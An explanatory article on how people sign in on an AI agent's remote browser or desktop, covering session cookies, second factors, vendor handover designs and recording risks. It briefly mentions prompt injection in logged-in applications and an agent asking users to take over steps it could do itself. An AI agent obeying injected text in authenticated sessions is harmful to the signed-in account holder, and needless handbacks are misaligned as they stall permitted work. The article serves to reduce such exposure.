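# Human sign-in on an AI agent's computer: how login handover works, what it exposes and how to limit the exposure

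## Signing in and staying signed in on an agent's computer

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out a task over many steps. Some agents work through a web browser, or through a whole desktop with a pointer and a keyboard. Many of the tasks people want to give agents require a login. In many products, when the agent reaches a page that requires a password, it passes control to a person, who signs in and passes control back. This exchange is a *handover*. The *agent's machine* is the computer on which the agent acts. It may be the person's own laptop, a virtual machine (a computer simulated in software) or a browser in a data centre.

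The person's part in a handover is short, but the agent's browser stays signed in to the website as that person afterwards, sometimes for weeks. The agent may not be the only thing on the machine that can use that access. Both problems result from how an agent operates a computer and how a website keeps track of who has signed in.

### How an agent operates a computer

The agent works in a loop. According to the survey *Efficient GUI Agents* (2026) (GUI stands for graphical user interface), each turn starts from the user's goal, the current state of the screen and whatever the agent has kept from earlier turns. The model may receive the screen as a screenshot, as the page's HTML, or as an accessibility tree, the structured description of a page that screen readers use. Each turn ends in one action, such as a click, typing, a scroll, a drag or a switch to another application. The agent then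 checks the screen again and starts the next turn. *The Agent Clicks Approve* (Hossen, 2026) describes browser agents in nearly the same terms: the surrounding software turns the page into something the model can read, the model returns one or more actions, and the software executes them.

The model acts on the machine only through the developer's program. In Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, the company's documentation for developers building on its Claude models, the model outputs a request, such as a left click at certain coordinates. The developer's program performs the click, captures the result and sends it back. Claude can also output a short batch of actions (click, type, take a screenshot), which the program should run in order, stopping at the first failure. Google's *Computer use* describes the same cycle. In one of OpenAI's examples, the output for a single turn is a click followed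 by typing the word "penguin". OpenAI also offers a variant, which it recommends for its GPT-6 Astra model, where the model writes a short script and the developer's program runs it on the machine, so one turn can contain many operations.

The model receives only what the program sends it. The browser's stored data, including any login, stays on the machine, so a login can outlast the conversation with the model or disappear before the conversation ends. OpenAI warns developers that continuing a conversation does not restore a browser session or a login.

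### Why the agent stops at a login page

An agent often can't sign in by itself because it has neither the password nor the code requested after it, which appears on the person's phone. A cloud browser also starts with no saved logins. According to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, the remote browser that ChatGPT operates does not use the saved passwords, cookies or existing sign-ins from the person's own browser, so a site where the person is signed in on their laptop will still show the agent a login page.

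OpenAI's policy tells developers to keep a human in the loop for "authenticated flows", purchases and destructive actions. The model should never guess a password or a one-time code (a short number that works once or for a short time). Typing either into a form counts as transmitting it, so the agent needs consent before it types. An agent may log in to a site that the user asked it to visit if the user's first request explicitly allowed the login. Only a person may complete the final step of a password change or bypass a browser safety warning.

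Anthropic also explains how a developer can put a username and password into the model's prompt. It warns that work inside logged-in applications raises the risk of bad outcomes from *prompt injection*, which is text that someone places in content the agent reads to make the agent follow their instructions.

An agent can sign in by itself if someone gives it the password, but the password then becomes part of the model's input. OpenAI tells ChatGPT users never to paste passwords or security codes into the chat. When ChatGPT's cloud browser reaches a supported sign-in page, it pauses and presents a separate form, which sends what the person types to the remote browser without showing it to the model. Other products let the person briefly operate the agent's browser directly. Both forms of handover get the agent past the login page without giving it the password. This is worth doing, but the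 agent still has the signed-in session to work with after the person has gone.

### From password to cookie

Authentication means checking that someone is who they claim to be. The *Authentication Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a security project for web developers, describes it as testing one or more "authenticators", such as passwords, fingerprints or security tokens. A *session* is the period after authentication when the site treats a browser as signed in without repeating the test.

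Websites need sessions because HTTP, the protocol that browsers and servers use to communicate, has no built-in way to connect one request with the next, as MDN's *Session management*, a guide for web developers, explains. Without sessions, a server would have to ask for the password again at every click, which few people would tolerate. NIST's *Session Management*, a chapter of the US standards agency's July 2025 digital identity guidelines, adds that this would harm security, because people who must keep proving who they are find workarounds that defeat the purpose.

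A typical sign-in with two proofs goes like this:

1. The browser requests a private page. The request contains no evidence of a session, so the server returns the login page.
2. The person enters a username and password, and the server checks them.
3. The server then requires a *second factor*, a further proof of identity, for instance a six-digit one-time code from an app on the person's phone. The password is something the person knows and the phone is something the person has. Proofs of two different kinds make this *multi-factor authentication* (MFA).
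4. The server generates a random value, the session ID, records which account it belongs to, and sends it to the browser in a *session cookie*, a small piece of data for the browser to store.
5. The browser attaches the cookie to every later request to that site. The server looks up the ID, finds the account and responds accordingly. Neither the password nor the code travels again.

The cookie itself is a short string. *Cookies* (Bingler, West and Wilander, 2023), a draft of the technical standard for cookies, gives the example `SID=31d4d96e407aad42`, which the server sends once and the browser returns unchanged from then on. (The Internet Engineering Task Force has since approved a later version as a Proposed Standard, according to its *Protocol Action*.) The sixteen hexadecimal characters make 64 bits, the minimum length NIST allows for a session secret. That gives about 18 billion billion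 possible values, far too many to guess, compared with one million for a six-digit code.

Anyone who holds a session cookie can use it. NIST states that cookies "are not authenticators" and that a session continues because the two ends share a secret. The server checks whether a request contains the secret, but this check doesn't identify the person or program that sent the request. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012) defines a bearer token as one that any party in possession of it can use. The definition covers a different kind of token, but an ordinary session cookie behaves the same way. The *Session Management Cheat Sheet*, another OWASP guide, describes the session ID as "temporarily equivalent to the strongest authentication method" that the application used, so a cookie issued after a password and a code gives its holder the same access as entering both.

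MFA protects the sign-in itself, but once the user has signed in, an ordinary session cookie works for anyone who can use it.

A session cookie can be used in two ways. Someone can copy it and load it into a browser elsewhere. *Attackers are stealing signed-in sessions to get around MFA* (Gibson, 2026) reports a security vendor's warning that criminals now do this to business email accounts. A program can also use the cookie in the browser where it is stored, without reading its value. According to MDN, even if a site sets a cookie so that scripts on its pages cannot read it, a malicious script can still send requests from the user's browser, and the browser will attach the cookie to them. An agent uses the cookie in much the same way, but without malice. When it clicks a button, the browser adds the cookie to the request, and the server accepts the request as the account holder's.

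According to MDN, a site may require a fresh sign-in before a risky operation, such as a password change, or when the session appears at a new internet address. Some newer systems create a *device-bound session*, in which the browser must keep proving that it holds a key stored on one device. This makes a copied cookie far less useful, but it does little about the agent, because the agent works in the browser that can use the key.

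### The bookkeeper's session

The sections that follow use one example. A bookkeeper at a small firm asks a cloud agent to match a month's invoices against payments in the firm's online accounting site. The agent opens the site and stops at the login page. The bookkeeper signs in on the agent's machine with a password and a six-digit code from a phone, then returns control and goes to do something else. The site keeps the session open for 30 days. Besides the browser, the machine has several installed software packages and a terminal, where typed commands run programs and read files.

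All of these details are assumptions and do not describe any one product, but they are plausible. OpenAI lists reconciling invoices among the tasks people can give ChatGPT's cloud browser, and says a sign-in there persists for future tasks until it expires. Anthropic notes that Claude typically uses a command-line tool alongside its screen controls, and the desktop it describes comes with Firefox, an office suite and a file manager.

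The 30 days are generous for an account that holds a firm's finances. NIST's *Authentication Assurance Levels* sorts sign-ins into three grades and gives each a time limit, after which the person should prove their identity again:

| NIST level | Proof at sign-in | Longest session | Longest inactivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One factor is enough | 30 days | No limit required |
| 2 | Two different factors | 24 hours | 1 hour |
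| 3 | A key that cannot leave its device, plus a password or another second factor | 12 hours | 15 minutes |

NIST accepts a password with a one-time code at level 2, so by this standard the bookkeeper's session should end within a day. The 30 days match the limit for the weakest level. NIST writes these rules for US government services, and a commercial accounting site can set a different limit.

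An inactivity limit is meant to end a session when a person walks away without logging out, but it may not do so while an agent is working. On most sites, requests from the browser reset the timer. An agent that clicks through invoices all evening can therefore keep the session open after the bookkeeper has left.

### Four parties on one machine

The accounting site treats the bookkeeper and the agent as one user. Hossen defines the session as the browser state that authenticates the agent's requests as the user, and the site has no routine way to tell the bookkeeper's clicks from the agent's. Four parties are on the other side of the connection, and they differ a good deal in what they know and what they can access.

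The person knows the password and has the phone. The bookkeeper can also stop paying attention, which is the reason for using an agent. ChatGPT's cloud browser, for example, keeps working after the person closes the laptop.

The *model* runs on an AI company's servers, separate from the agent's computer. It receives screenshots or page text and returns requests for action. It may never have received the password, and it doesn't need the cookie's value. It can still use any control on the signed-in page unless the program that carries out its requests blocks the action.

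The *other software on the machine* includes the terminal, the installed packages, and any browser extensions or background programs. A package runs the code its author wrote, however well the model behaves. This software is not fully separate from the model, because a model with access to the terminal can start its own programs, which then have whatever file access the machine allows.

The *company that runs the machine* controls the underlying computer. It may be the company that runs the model, as with ChatGPT's cloud browser, or a separate business. OpenAI gives developers instructions for connecting its models to browsers and desktops from firms such as Browserbase and E2B, and reminds them that the machine's provider has its own data policy. When the two companies are separate, the model company receives the screenshots of the bookkeeper's accounts, while the machine's provider runs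 the browser that holds the cookie.

In all four cases, what a party can see is separate from what it can do. A model that never saw the password can still alter a payment record, and a company that never touches the accounts may be able to record the screen on which they appear. An assessment of the exposure should therefore cover both what each party can see and what it can do at every stage, from the first password prompt to the end of the 30 days.

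## How a person takes over, signs in and returns control

In most products, the person does a *takeover*, operating the agent's browser or desktop directly. Some services provide a *control link*, a web address that lets anyone who opens it see and operate the agent's live browser. ChatGPT presents a separate *secure sign-in form* at supported login pages. The handover goes through much the same stages in each case and can fail at any of them.

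### From login page to working agent

1. **Agent working.** The agent moves through pages towards its goal. A site that blocks automated browsers may end the task here, before any login page appears. OpenAI warns that this can happen on sites that work normally in the person's own browser.
2. **Login detected.** The model, or a script around it, recognises that the page needs a person. It can miss the login page, or it can stop for no good reason. Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* lists this among Gemini's possible mistakes: asking the user to take over a step that it can normally do itself.
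3. **Person asked.** The product sends a notification, a chat message or a link. If the bookkeeper is in a meeting, the task just sits there. An attacker may also imitate the request.
4. **Person in control.** The agent has to stop acting, or two parties will be typing into one page. The remote browser may also have frozen, or shut down during the wait.
5. **Control returned or timed out.** The person presses a button, or a time limit passes. People forget the button. According to Google's *Use Gemini Agent for multi-step tasks in Gemini Apps*, returning the remote browser takes two taps, "End control" and then "Resume". Someone who stops after the first could wait a long time.
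6. **Login checked.** The software confirms that the browser is signed in, ideally to the right account. A press of "Done" only proves that somebody pressed "Done".
7. **Agent resumes.** The agent needs a fresh view of the page, because its last screenshot shows a login form. It may also have lost its place in the task, or the browser that held the new session.

### Taking over a remote browser

On 23 January 2025, OpenAI released Operator, an agent with its own remote browser, to Pro subscribers in the United States. According to *Introducing Operator* (2025), OpenAI trained it to ask the user to take over for logins, payment details and CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to block bots. The user could also take control at any time. OpenAI said that Operator did not collect or screenshot what the user entered in takeover mode.

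In July 2025 OpenAI merged Operator into ChatGPT agent. When a task needed a login, the agent paused and the user chose "Take over browser" from a menu. OpenAI again said, in *ChatGPT agent*, that it captured no screenshots while the user had control. Afterwards the agent tried to continue where it had stopped, but OpenAI warned that it might have to re-establish the run or prompt the user again. OpenAI has since withdrawn both products and directs people to ChatGPT Work, its current product for longer tasks.

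The rule about screenshots is sensible because it keeps the model from seeing the screen while the person types, but it doesn't cover the first screenshot after the person returns control. If the bookkeeper mistypes the password, clicks the "show password" icon to find the error, then gives up and hands the browser back, that screenshot could show the password in readable text. It is safer to return control only from a page that displays no secrets.

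ChatGPT Work keeps takeover mainly as a fallback. OpenAI says that when ChatGPT gets stuck, it asks the user to take over on a phone or computer. A user can also ask to take over and receive a link that opens the remote browser. OpenAI's current privacy statements are less clear about this route. On its help page, OpenAI promises that the model cannot see a username or password entered through the secure form, but it makes no such promise about the takeover link and does not repeat its old statement about screenshots. Screenshots may well still stop during a takeover, but users cannot tell from the help page.

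A task that starts without a takeover may need one later. Google's Gemini Spark agent can work in the person's own Chrome browser, where it has access to every site the person is already signed in to. Google says that if the person shuts the laptop, Spark might continue in a remote browser. If a site asks for a sign-in there, the task stops until the person takes over.

### The sign-in form in ChatGPT Work

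OpenAI added sign-in to ChatGPT Work's cloud browser on 25 August 2026, at first for Plus and Pro subscribers, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes* (2026). Before the form appears, a second model checks the request for signs of phishing. The user then sees the site's address and a preview of the login page, and can open the live page to inspect it. The user types the username and password, or has a password manager fill them in, and adds a security code if the site requires one.

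With this form, the user fills in two or three fields instead of steering a whole browser from a phone screen. The password still passes through the agent's machine, because the remote browser has to submit it to the accounting site. OpenAI says it does not store the password. It also says the model cannot see the username or password, but it does not mention the security code. Exposing the code would be less serious, because a one-time code is useless soon after the person enters it.

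All of this is OpenAI's own description. One outside test comes from MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work’s New Cloud Browser Feature*, which the Apple news site published the day after the launch. The results were mixed:

- In Safari on a Mac, the reviewer could not get the feature to work at all.
- Some websites had security measures that prevented the login.
- In other cases ChatGPT asked for a manual takeover, but the interface froze or the login panels never appeared.
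- On an iPhone, a site with a simple username and password worked as OpenAI describes.
- Apple's dashboard for affiliate links needed a manual takeover to get past a CAPTCHA, which worked after several challenges.

After signing in on the iPhone, the reviewer could also use both working sites from the Mac, because the session was in the cloud browser and not on either device.

The MacStories test shows that a handover can fail between the request and the moment the person gets control. One reviewer trying a few sites is too small a sample to estimate a failure rate, and OpenAI may have fixed some of these problems since. MacStories tested only whether signing in worked, and repeated OpenAI's account of what the model can see.

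Anthropic's Claude in Chrome extension, which works in the person's own browser, has another way to avoid the typing. When it reaches a login page, it can request the login from the password manager 1Password. According to Anthropic's *Get started with 1Password for Claude*, 1Password shows the person which login Claude has requested. The person approves it, chooses another or refuses, and confirms with a fingerprint or other biometric check. 1Password then fills in the page. Anthropic says the password and any one-time code never enter Claude's context, the material the model works from.

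If the site rejects the login, 1Password clears the filled values before it returns control, so a password it filled doesn't stay in the form for the next screenshot. The feature is in beta and needs Claude's desktop app on macOS. In Chrome, Google Password Manager can similarly sign in to a site for Gemini, with the user's permission and without sharing the password with Gemini. In both cases the person gives permission but types nothing, so they don't need to take over. These are again the companies' own accounts.

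### Cloudflare's control link, step by step

Developers who build their own agents often rent remote browsers and need a way to bring a person in. Cloudflare's Browser Run is one service that provides these browsers. In April 2026, Cloudflare (2026) announced that a person could open the address of a running browser and step in, but the agent had no built-in way to request help. On 28 July, Cloudflare added a handoff command that lets it do so. The script now sends instructions and waits for a completion event, which Cloudflare notes replaces manual polling (repeatedly checking the page).

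The commands extend the Chrome DevTools Protocol (CDP), which lets one program control a Chrome browser from outside. In the worked example in Cloudflare's *Human in the Loop*, a script opens GitHub's login page and then does the following:

1. It requests a control link for that browser tab with the command `Cloudflare.getLiveView`.
2. It passes the link to a person. Cloudflare suggests Slack, email or a display in the developer's own interface, and leaves the choice to the developer.
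3. It starts listening for an event named `Cloudflare.handoffComplete`. It does this before starting the handoff, so that it cannot miss a quick reply.
4. It sends `Cloudflare.handoff` with an instruction for the person and a time limit, and receives an ID for the handoff.
5. The person opens the link, signs in and selects "Done" or "Failed".
6. The script receives the completion event, which reports success or gives a reason for failure. The event also arrives if the time limit passes first.
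7. The script continues with its task, or prints an error and closes the browser.

The link, the handoff and the browser have separate time limits. According to Cloudflare's *Live View*, a person has five minutes by default to connect through the link, and the developer can set this to anything from one minute to an hour. Once connected, the person can stay past that deadline. The handoff can last up to 30 minutes, or indefinitely if the developer sets no limit. The browser also has an idle limit, which is ten minutes in Cloudflare's example.

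The link can expire before the handoff does. In the example, the link lasts five minutes and the handoff ten. If the bookkeeper opens the message after six minutes, the link no longer works, but the script keeps waiting for another four. A developer can avoid this by making the link last at least as long as the handoff, although a longer-lived link also gives anyone else who obtains it more time to use it.

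On other services, too, the browser can close before the person has finished signing in. Browserless' *Hybrid Automation* warns developers that setting a time limit on the control link does not keep the browser open for that long. At Browser Use, the agent's first run ends at the login page and a second run continues after the person has signed in. The browser stays open between runs for about two minutes, which the developer can extend to a maximum of 15. If the bookkeeper takes longer, the second run starts in a new browser without the page the bookkeeper was using.

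The completion event also leaves a gap at the sixth stage, the login check. Cloudflare's example script prints that the login succeeded as soon as the event reports success, but the event shows only that the person selected "Done". The script doesn't check the page. Cloudflare's older method is clumsier but checks more. It polls GitHub's page until a hidden field that names the signed-in user is no longer empty, then reads the username. A careful developer would use both, the event to find out when the person has finished and the page to find out whether the login worked. For a bookkeeper with logins at two client firms, reading the account name could also catch a sign-in to the wrong firm's account.

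The script in the example doesn't act on the page during the handoff only because its code is waiting for the event, so a badly written script could keep clicking while the person types. A handoff also works only with the kind of link that shows a single tab, so the person may not be able to reach a login that opens in a second window.

### Signing in on a shared desktop

Some agents have a whole virtual desktop, and the person takes over by controlling that desktop remotely. In the coding agent Devin, the person opens a "Desktop" tab and uses the browser there. According to Devin's documentation, this works for multi-factor prompts, CAPTCHAs and the redirects of single sign-on (SSO), in which one company account gives access to many sites. The person can then ask Devin to save the browser's state for later use.

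Cursor's *Capabilities* describes a similar arrangement for Cursor's cloud coding agents. Each agent has an isolated virtual machine with a full desktop, and the user can take control and hand it back at any time. Cursor presents this as a way to try out the software the agent is building. The same controls would let a person sign in to a website, but Cursor gives no separate procedure for it and does not say there what the agent can observe during the sign-in.

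Microsoft's Researcher, an agent in Microsoft 365 Copilot, uses a temporary, isolated Windows machine (a sandbox) in Microsoft's cloud. *Introducing Researcher with Computer Use in Microsoft 365 Copilot*, a post by a Microsoft employee (gauravanand, 2025), explains the design. The machine has a browser and a terminal, and the model receives screenshots of the browser and the terminal's output. When a site needs a login, the user takes control through a secure screen-sharing connection. The post also states that no user credentials "persist or are transferred to or from the sandbox". That can't be literally true of a password typed during a takeover, which has to reach the browser inside the sandbox. The statement more likely means that Microsoft does not copy the user's existing logins onto the machine or keep new ones when the session ends.

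A reader commented under the post that they wanted Researcher to check some dashboards that required a company login, but the company's policy did not allow logins from external devices. A better interface would not fix this, because the site will refuse the agent's machine even if the person is in full control and has the right password.

Companies that build their own agents can give them cloud PCs through Microsoft's Windows 365 for Agents. Microsoft (2026) says a user can take control at any point, provide credentials and return control. It also says that the service resets the machine after the session, before anyone reuses it, and that no credentials persist. The reset and credential removal protect the next user, but they don't affect what happens between the bookkeeper's sign-in and the end of the agent's work.

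### What the model receives and what a recording keeps

Pausing the screenshots keeps a password from the model, but a separate recording system may still store it. Companies that rent out browsers offer recordings, which can be very detailed, to help developers find out why a task failed.

AWS's *Session Recording and Replay* covers AgentCore, Amazon's service for running agents, where a person can take control of a live browser and release it again. Cloudflare's *Session recording* and the documentation of Browserbase, another browser host, describe comparable features:

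| Service | On by default? | What the recording includes | Where, or for how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS AgentCore | No | Page changes, clicks, form interactions, CDP events, network requests | In the customer's own storage |
| Browserbase | Yes | Video replay, CDP events, network requests and responses | Usually up to 30 days |
| Cloudflare | No | Page changes, mouse and keyboard events, network requests with headers and contents | 30 days |

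The network requests deserve the most attention. When the bookkeeper presses "Sign in", the browser normally sends the username and password to the accounting site in a request. Encryption protects that request in transit, but a recorder attached to the browser can copy it in readable form. Cloudflare masks the contents of input fields in the replay, so someone watching it will not see the password. However, its network record includes the headers and contents of requests and responses where they are available, so it could contain the password from the login request and the new session cookie from the response. AWS's recording page does not mention masking.

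Browserbase advises developers to switch off both logging and recording for sessions that handle passwords or other sensitive data. The live view still works with both off, so a person can still sign in.

However, the developer chooses these settings when creating the session on Browserbase and when setting up the browser on AWS, and Cloudflare requires the choice at the start. If an agent runs into an unexpected login page halfway through a task, recording may therefore already be on when the person arrives. The safer default is to leave recording off for any agent that might need a handover, though this will make some failures harder to investigate.

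Developers can check a hosting company's claims about this by signing in to a test site with a made-up password and then searching the recording for it. AWS puts the recording files in the customer's own storage, and Cloudflare lets customers download the network record. Ordinary ChatGPT users have no comparable way to check what OpenAI captured during a sign-in.

Consumer products have fewer recording settings. Google warns that if a user shares a chat in which Gemini operated a remote browser, the public link includes screenshots of what Gemini did there. Google tells users to take control before entering passwords and to type them into the web page, never into the chat. On the page with this advice, Google does not say whether the screenshots stop while the user has control. Microsoft does not say in its post on Researcher either.

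The agent's turn and the person's turn are even less clearly separated when the agent works in the person's own browser. Anthropic's *Get started with Claude in Chrome* describes a side panel that stays open beside the page, and Anthropic says that Claude takes screenshots of the active tab when someone opens that panel. If a person signs in by hand with the panel open, the login page could end up in a screenshot. Most sites show a password as dots, but a one-time code usually appears as ordinary digits. Closing the panel before signing in, or using 1Password, is an easy precaution.

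### When the agent types the password

The products above try to keep the password away from the model. In an example from Browser Use's *2FA*, a guide to logins that need a second factor, the developer instead writes the username and password into the agent's instructions and tells the agent to stop before the second factor. A person then completes that step in the live view, and the agent continues.

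This gets the agent signed in, but it puts the password, which may work for years, in the model's input and in any log that includes the developer's instructions. The secret it protects, the six-digit code, would have expired within a minute or so anyway. Holding back the code still helps on a site that asks for one at every login, because nobody can start a new session there with the password alone. It doesn't help if the bookkeeper has reused that password on a site without a second factor.

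In another example from the same guide, the person types everything into the live view, including the password. This takes the bookkeeper a few more seconds, but the password never has to appear in the agent's instructions.

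## Which second factors work when the browser is on another machine

The bookkeeper can read a six-digit code from a phone and type it into a browser in a data centre, because the code works wherever the browser is. Two other second factors, security keys and *passkeys*, usually have to be close to the browser that is signing in. A security key is a small device that a person plugs into a computer or taps against it. A passkey is a cryptographic key, held by a device or password manager, that works for one website.

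They are also the factors that best resist *phishing*, in which an attacker uses a fake site to capture someone's login. So a handover may be harder for a person who has protected an account well than for someone who relies on text messages. This table's last column follows NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements*, which sets rules for each kind of proof.

| Second factor | Can a person complete it on a distant machine? | Phishing-resistant under NIST's rules? |
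|---|---|---|
| Code by text message | Yes | No, and NIST restricts its use |
| Code by email | Yes | No, and NIST does not accept it |
| Code from an authenticator app | Yes | No |
| Phone approval with a single tap | Yes, even without seeing the browser | No, and NIST does not accept it |
| Phone approval with number matching | Yes, if the person can see the number in the agent's browser | No |
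| Security key | Only if software forwards the request | Yes |
| Passkey on a phone | Normally only if the phone is nearby, or if software forwards the request | Yes |

### Codes by text message and email

When a site sends a code, the person reads it on their own device and types it into the agent's browser. NIST allows such a code to last up to ten minutes, which is usually enough for a handover. Some agent services allow less time. CloudCruise, a company that runs browser agents, gives the person five minutes to supply a code before the run fails, according to its guide *Two-Factor Authentication*.

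NIST discourages codes sent by text message. An organisation that uses them must assess the risk, offer an alternative and plan for when NIST stops accepting them. NIST bars emailed codes as a second factor, although commercial sites can still use them. Some sites email a login link instead of a code. If the bookkeeper opens the link on a phone, it may sign in the phone's browser and leave the agent at the login page, so the bookkeeper would have to copy the link into the agent's browser.

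### How an authenticator app calculates a code

An authenticator app doesn't receive its codes from the site. The app and the site share a secret key, often called the *seed*, and each calculates the code from the seed and the time. M'Raihi, Machani and colleagues (2011), in *TOTP*, the specification also known as RFC 6238, define the calculation:

T = floor((current time − T0) / 30)

code = Truncate(HMAC-SHA-1(K, T))

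The current time is the number of seconds since midnight UTC on 1 January 1970. T0 is normally zero, so T is the number of complete 30-second steps since then. K is the seed. HMAC-SHA-1, a keyed hash function, mixes the seed and the step number into 20 bytes that look random. "Truncate" shortens those bytes to a few digits.

The specification includes test values, so that programmers can check their software. One of them uses the text "12345678901234567890" as the seed and a time of 59 seconds. M'Raihi (2005), in *HOTP Algorithm*, the older method that TOTP extends, gives the intermediate results:

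1. Divide 59 by 30 and round down. T is 1.
2. Calculate the keyed hash of 1. In hexadecimal, the result is `75a48a19d4cbe100644e8ac1397eea747a2d33ab`.
3. Take the last hexadecimal digit, `b`, which means 11. Skip the first 11 bytes of the hash and take the next four, `c1397eea`.
4. Set the first bit of those four bytes to zero, which gives `41397eea`, or 1,094,287,082 in decimal.
5. Keep the last six digits. The code is **287082**.

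The 2011 test value has eight digits, 94287082, but the calculation is the same.

The code is calculated from only the seed and the time, not the website's address, the session or the browser, so it works equally well from the bookkeeper's laptop and from a data centre. For the same reason, an attacker's fake site can collect the code and enter it on the real site before it expires. NIST does not consider any typed code phishing-resistant, because typing a code does not tie it to a particular session.

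The time limit helps only a little. M'Raihi and colleagues recommend that a site accept codes from the current step and at most one earlier step. A code keeps working for roughly 30 to 60 seconds after the bookkeeper reads it, depending on how far through the step the clock was. That leaves little time on a slow remote browser. Each code also works only once, so if the browser freezes just after a successful login, the bookkeeper has to wait for the next code to log in again.

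### Phone approvals

Some sites send a request to an app on the phone, and the person taps "Approve". The answer goes from the phone to the site without passing through the agent's machine, so this is the easiest factor to complete at a distance. It is also easy to approve a request by mistake. Attackers who have the password can send repeated requests until the account holder approves one to make them stop.

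With number matching, the site displays a number in the browser and the person types it into the phone. NIST accepts this method if the person has to transfer the number. It does not accept a method where the person compares two numbers and approves, because people approve without comparing them. It also does not accept one where the person chooses from a short list, because people can guess.

With number matching, the bookkeeper has to see the agent's browser during the handover to read the number. A takeover makes this easy. A form with fields for a username, password and code is less suitable, although ChatGPT's form lets the person open the live page. Number matching doesn't stop phishing, because a fake site can copy the number from the real one.

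A remote browser can also trigger extra checks. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) mention that a sign-in from a cloud service's internet address might lead a site to add controls. If the approval request shows a location, it will probably be the data centre's, so the bookkeeper can no longer treat an unfamiliar city as a warning sign.

### Why passkeys and security keys need to be nearby

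When someone registers a passkey or security key, the device creates a pair of keys for that site. It keeps the private key, which signs data, and the site stores the public key, which can only check signatures. W3C's *Web Authentication* (2026), the web standard for both factors, describes the later sign-in:

1. The site sends a challenge, a fresh random value. W3C's example uses 32 bytes.
2. The browser connects to the device that holds the private key and passes on the request.
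3. The person approves with a fingerprint or another deliberate gesture.
4. The device returns a signed response through the browser.
5. The site checks the signature and signs the person in, typically by setting a cookie.

The browser and the device allow only the site that registered a key to use it. A fake site at a similar address can't obtain a signature for the real one, even if it fools the person. NIST calls these factors phishing-resistant because they don't depend on the person noticing anything wrong.

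A legitimate handover passes this address check because the agent's browser is on the real accounting site. But a security key plugged into the bookkeeper's laptop can't complete the sign-in, because it has no connection to the virtual machine in a data centre where that browser runs.

A phone can use its passkey to sign in on another computer, but the usual method includes a test of nearness. FIDO Alliance's *Proximity Exchange Protocol* (2026), a working draft from the industry group behind passkeys, describes it:

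1. The computer displays a QR code that contains a public key and a random secret.
2. The phone scans the QR code and broadcasts a short Bluetooth message.
3. The computer picks up the message and uses the secret to confirm that it matches the QR code.
4. The phone and computer set up an encrypted channel, which can run over the internet, and exchange the challenge and signature.

Only the Bluetooth message has to travel directly between the two devices. NIST requires its range to be no more than 240 metres, based on Bluetooth's maximum expected range.

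The bookkeeper can scan the QR code in the live view, but the phone then broadcasts its Bluetooth message in the bookkeeper's office. The agent's machine never receives it, so the sign-in stops at the third step. The FIDO Alliance's draft lets a computer skip the QR code if it has connected to the phone before, but the computer must still receive the Bluetooth message.

The FIDO Alliance includes this test because a malicious website could display a QR code and persuade someone to scan it. A reply in a FIDO developer discussion, *Is the BLE advertisement message really necessary?* (BLE is Bluetooth Low Energy), adds that a QR code can appear in a remote session, so scanning it doesn't prove that the phone is near the computer. The test also blocks legitimate handovers, because they too involve scanning a code from a computer somewhere else.

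### When a remote desktop can forward the request

Remote-desktop software on the agent's machine can forward a passkey request from the browser to the person's laptop. The laptop passes the request to a security key in its USB port or to a nearby phone, then sends the signature back. The Bluetooth test can then succeed because the phone is near the laptop. NIST's rules leave room for network connections between a key and the computer that is signing in, if they are secure and resist eavesdropping and relay attacks.

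Forwarding needs support at both ends, and a control link that opens as an ordinary web page normally can't provide it. The bookkeeper's own browser lets only the accounting site use that site's passkey. The live view comes from the hosting company's address, so the bookkeeper can see the request on the remote screen but can't answer it.

Browser Use, CloudCruise and OpenAI do not describe forwarding in their sign-in instructions. CloudCruise supports app codes, text messages, email codes and emailed links. It says its option for asking a person works with "any factor type", but the example accepts only six digits, which rules out a passkey signature. OpenAI warns that ChatGPT's cloud browser may not support some sign-in steps. MacStories did not report trying a passkey in its test.

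Forwarding also requires trusting the browser on the agent's machine, because that browser reports which site is requesting the signature. Malicious software that controls the browser could request a signature for a different site. In the FIDO discussion, the reply about a compromised browser was that "all bets are off". The bookkeeper should read the site's name on the prompt and refuse any request that comes at an unexpected time.

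### Falling back to a weaker factor

If the passkey doesn't work, the site may offer another way to sign in, such as a code from an app. NIST's level 2 requires a site to offer at least one phishing-resistant option, but the site can also keep weaker ones. If the site accepts a code, the bookkeeper can use it to finish the handover.

If the account already allows codes, using one on the real site adds little risk. Adding text-message codes to a passkey-only account just so that an agent can sign in is a bad idea, because an attacker can then use the weaker method too, from anywhere and long after the agent has finished its task.

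Some accounts don't allow a weaker method. NIST's level 3, for example, always requires a phishing-resistant key. In April 2026 OpenAI introduced an optional setting for its accounts that requires two passkeys or security keys and removes password login, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives users option to ditch passwords* (2026). FIDO Alliance's *OpenAI will gate its most capable cyber models* notes that the setting lets users switch off the fallback methods that attackers target. Without forwarding, a person can't sign in to an account like this through a distant browser. The bookkeeper could instead run the agent in a browser on their own laptop, where the key works normally.

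### Completing a factor once or giving it away

When a bookkeeper types a code, the agent's browser can sign in once. The agent needs the bookkeeper again when that session ends. Several products avoid this by giving the agent a way to pass the second-factor check by itself.

Browser Use shows developers how to paste the seed, the secret from which every code is calculated, into the agent's instructions next to the username and password. The agent then runs a few lines of Python to calculate the current code. Browser Use recommends this for "fully autonomous 2FA without any human". However, anyone who obtains those instructions can also sign in without the human, because they contain both the password and the seed. M'Raihi and colleagues say that software should protect seeds from unauthorised access and use, and a prompt protects them poorly.

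CloudCruise also recommends storing the seed, but in an encrypted vault, which is safer than putting it in a prompt. It suggests switching accounts from text or email codes to an authenticator app so that the vault can hold the seed. Encryption makes the seed harder to steal, but the second factor still doesn't require a person.

Devin can store seeds too. *Secrets & Site Cookies*, a guide from Devin's developer, Cognition, tells users to upload a screenshot of the setup QR code, but only for accounts created for Devin, never for personal ones. This is good advice because a seed stored for the whole organisation is available in every member's future sessions, so a bookkeeper's colleague could start a task that uses it. Devin can require a person's approval before each use of a stored secret, but this setting is off by default. Even when it is on, the accounting site has no evidence of the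 approval.

Browser Use gives each agent session its own email address by default, so the agent can read codes sent there. A person can also forward a site's emails to that address or connect an existing Gmail account. Browser Use says that with forwarding, the agent sees only the verification emails, but its suggested rule forwards everything from the site's address, which could include password-reset links. Connecting a Gmail account is much riskier, because it may receive reset links for dozens of other sites.

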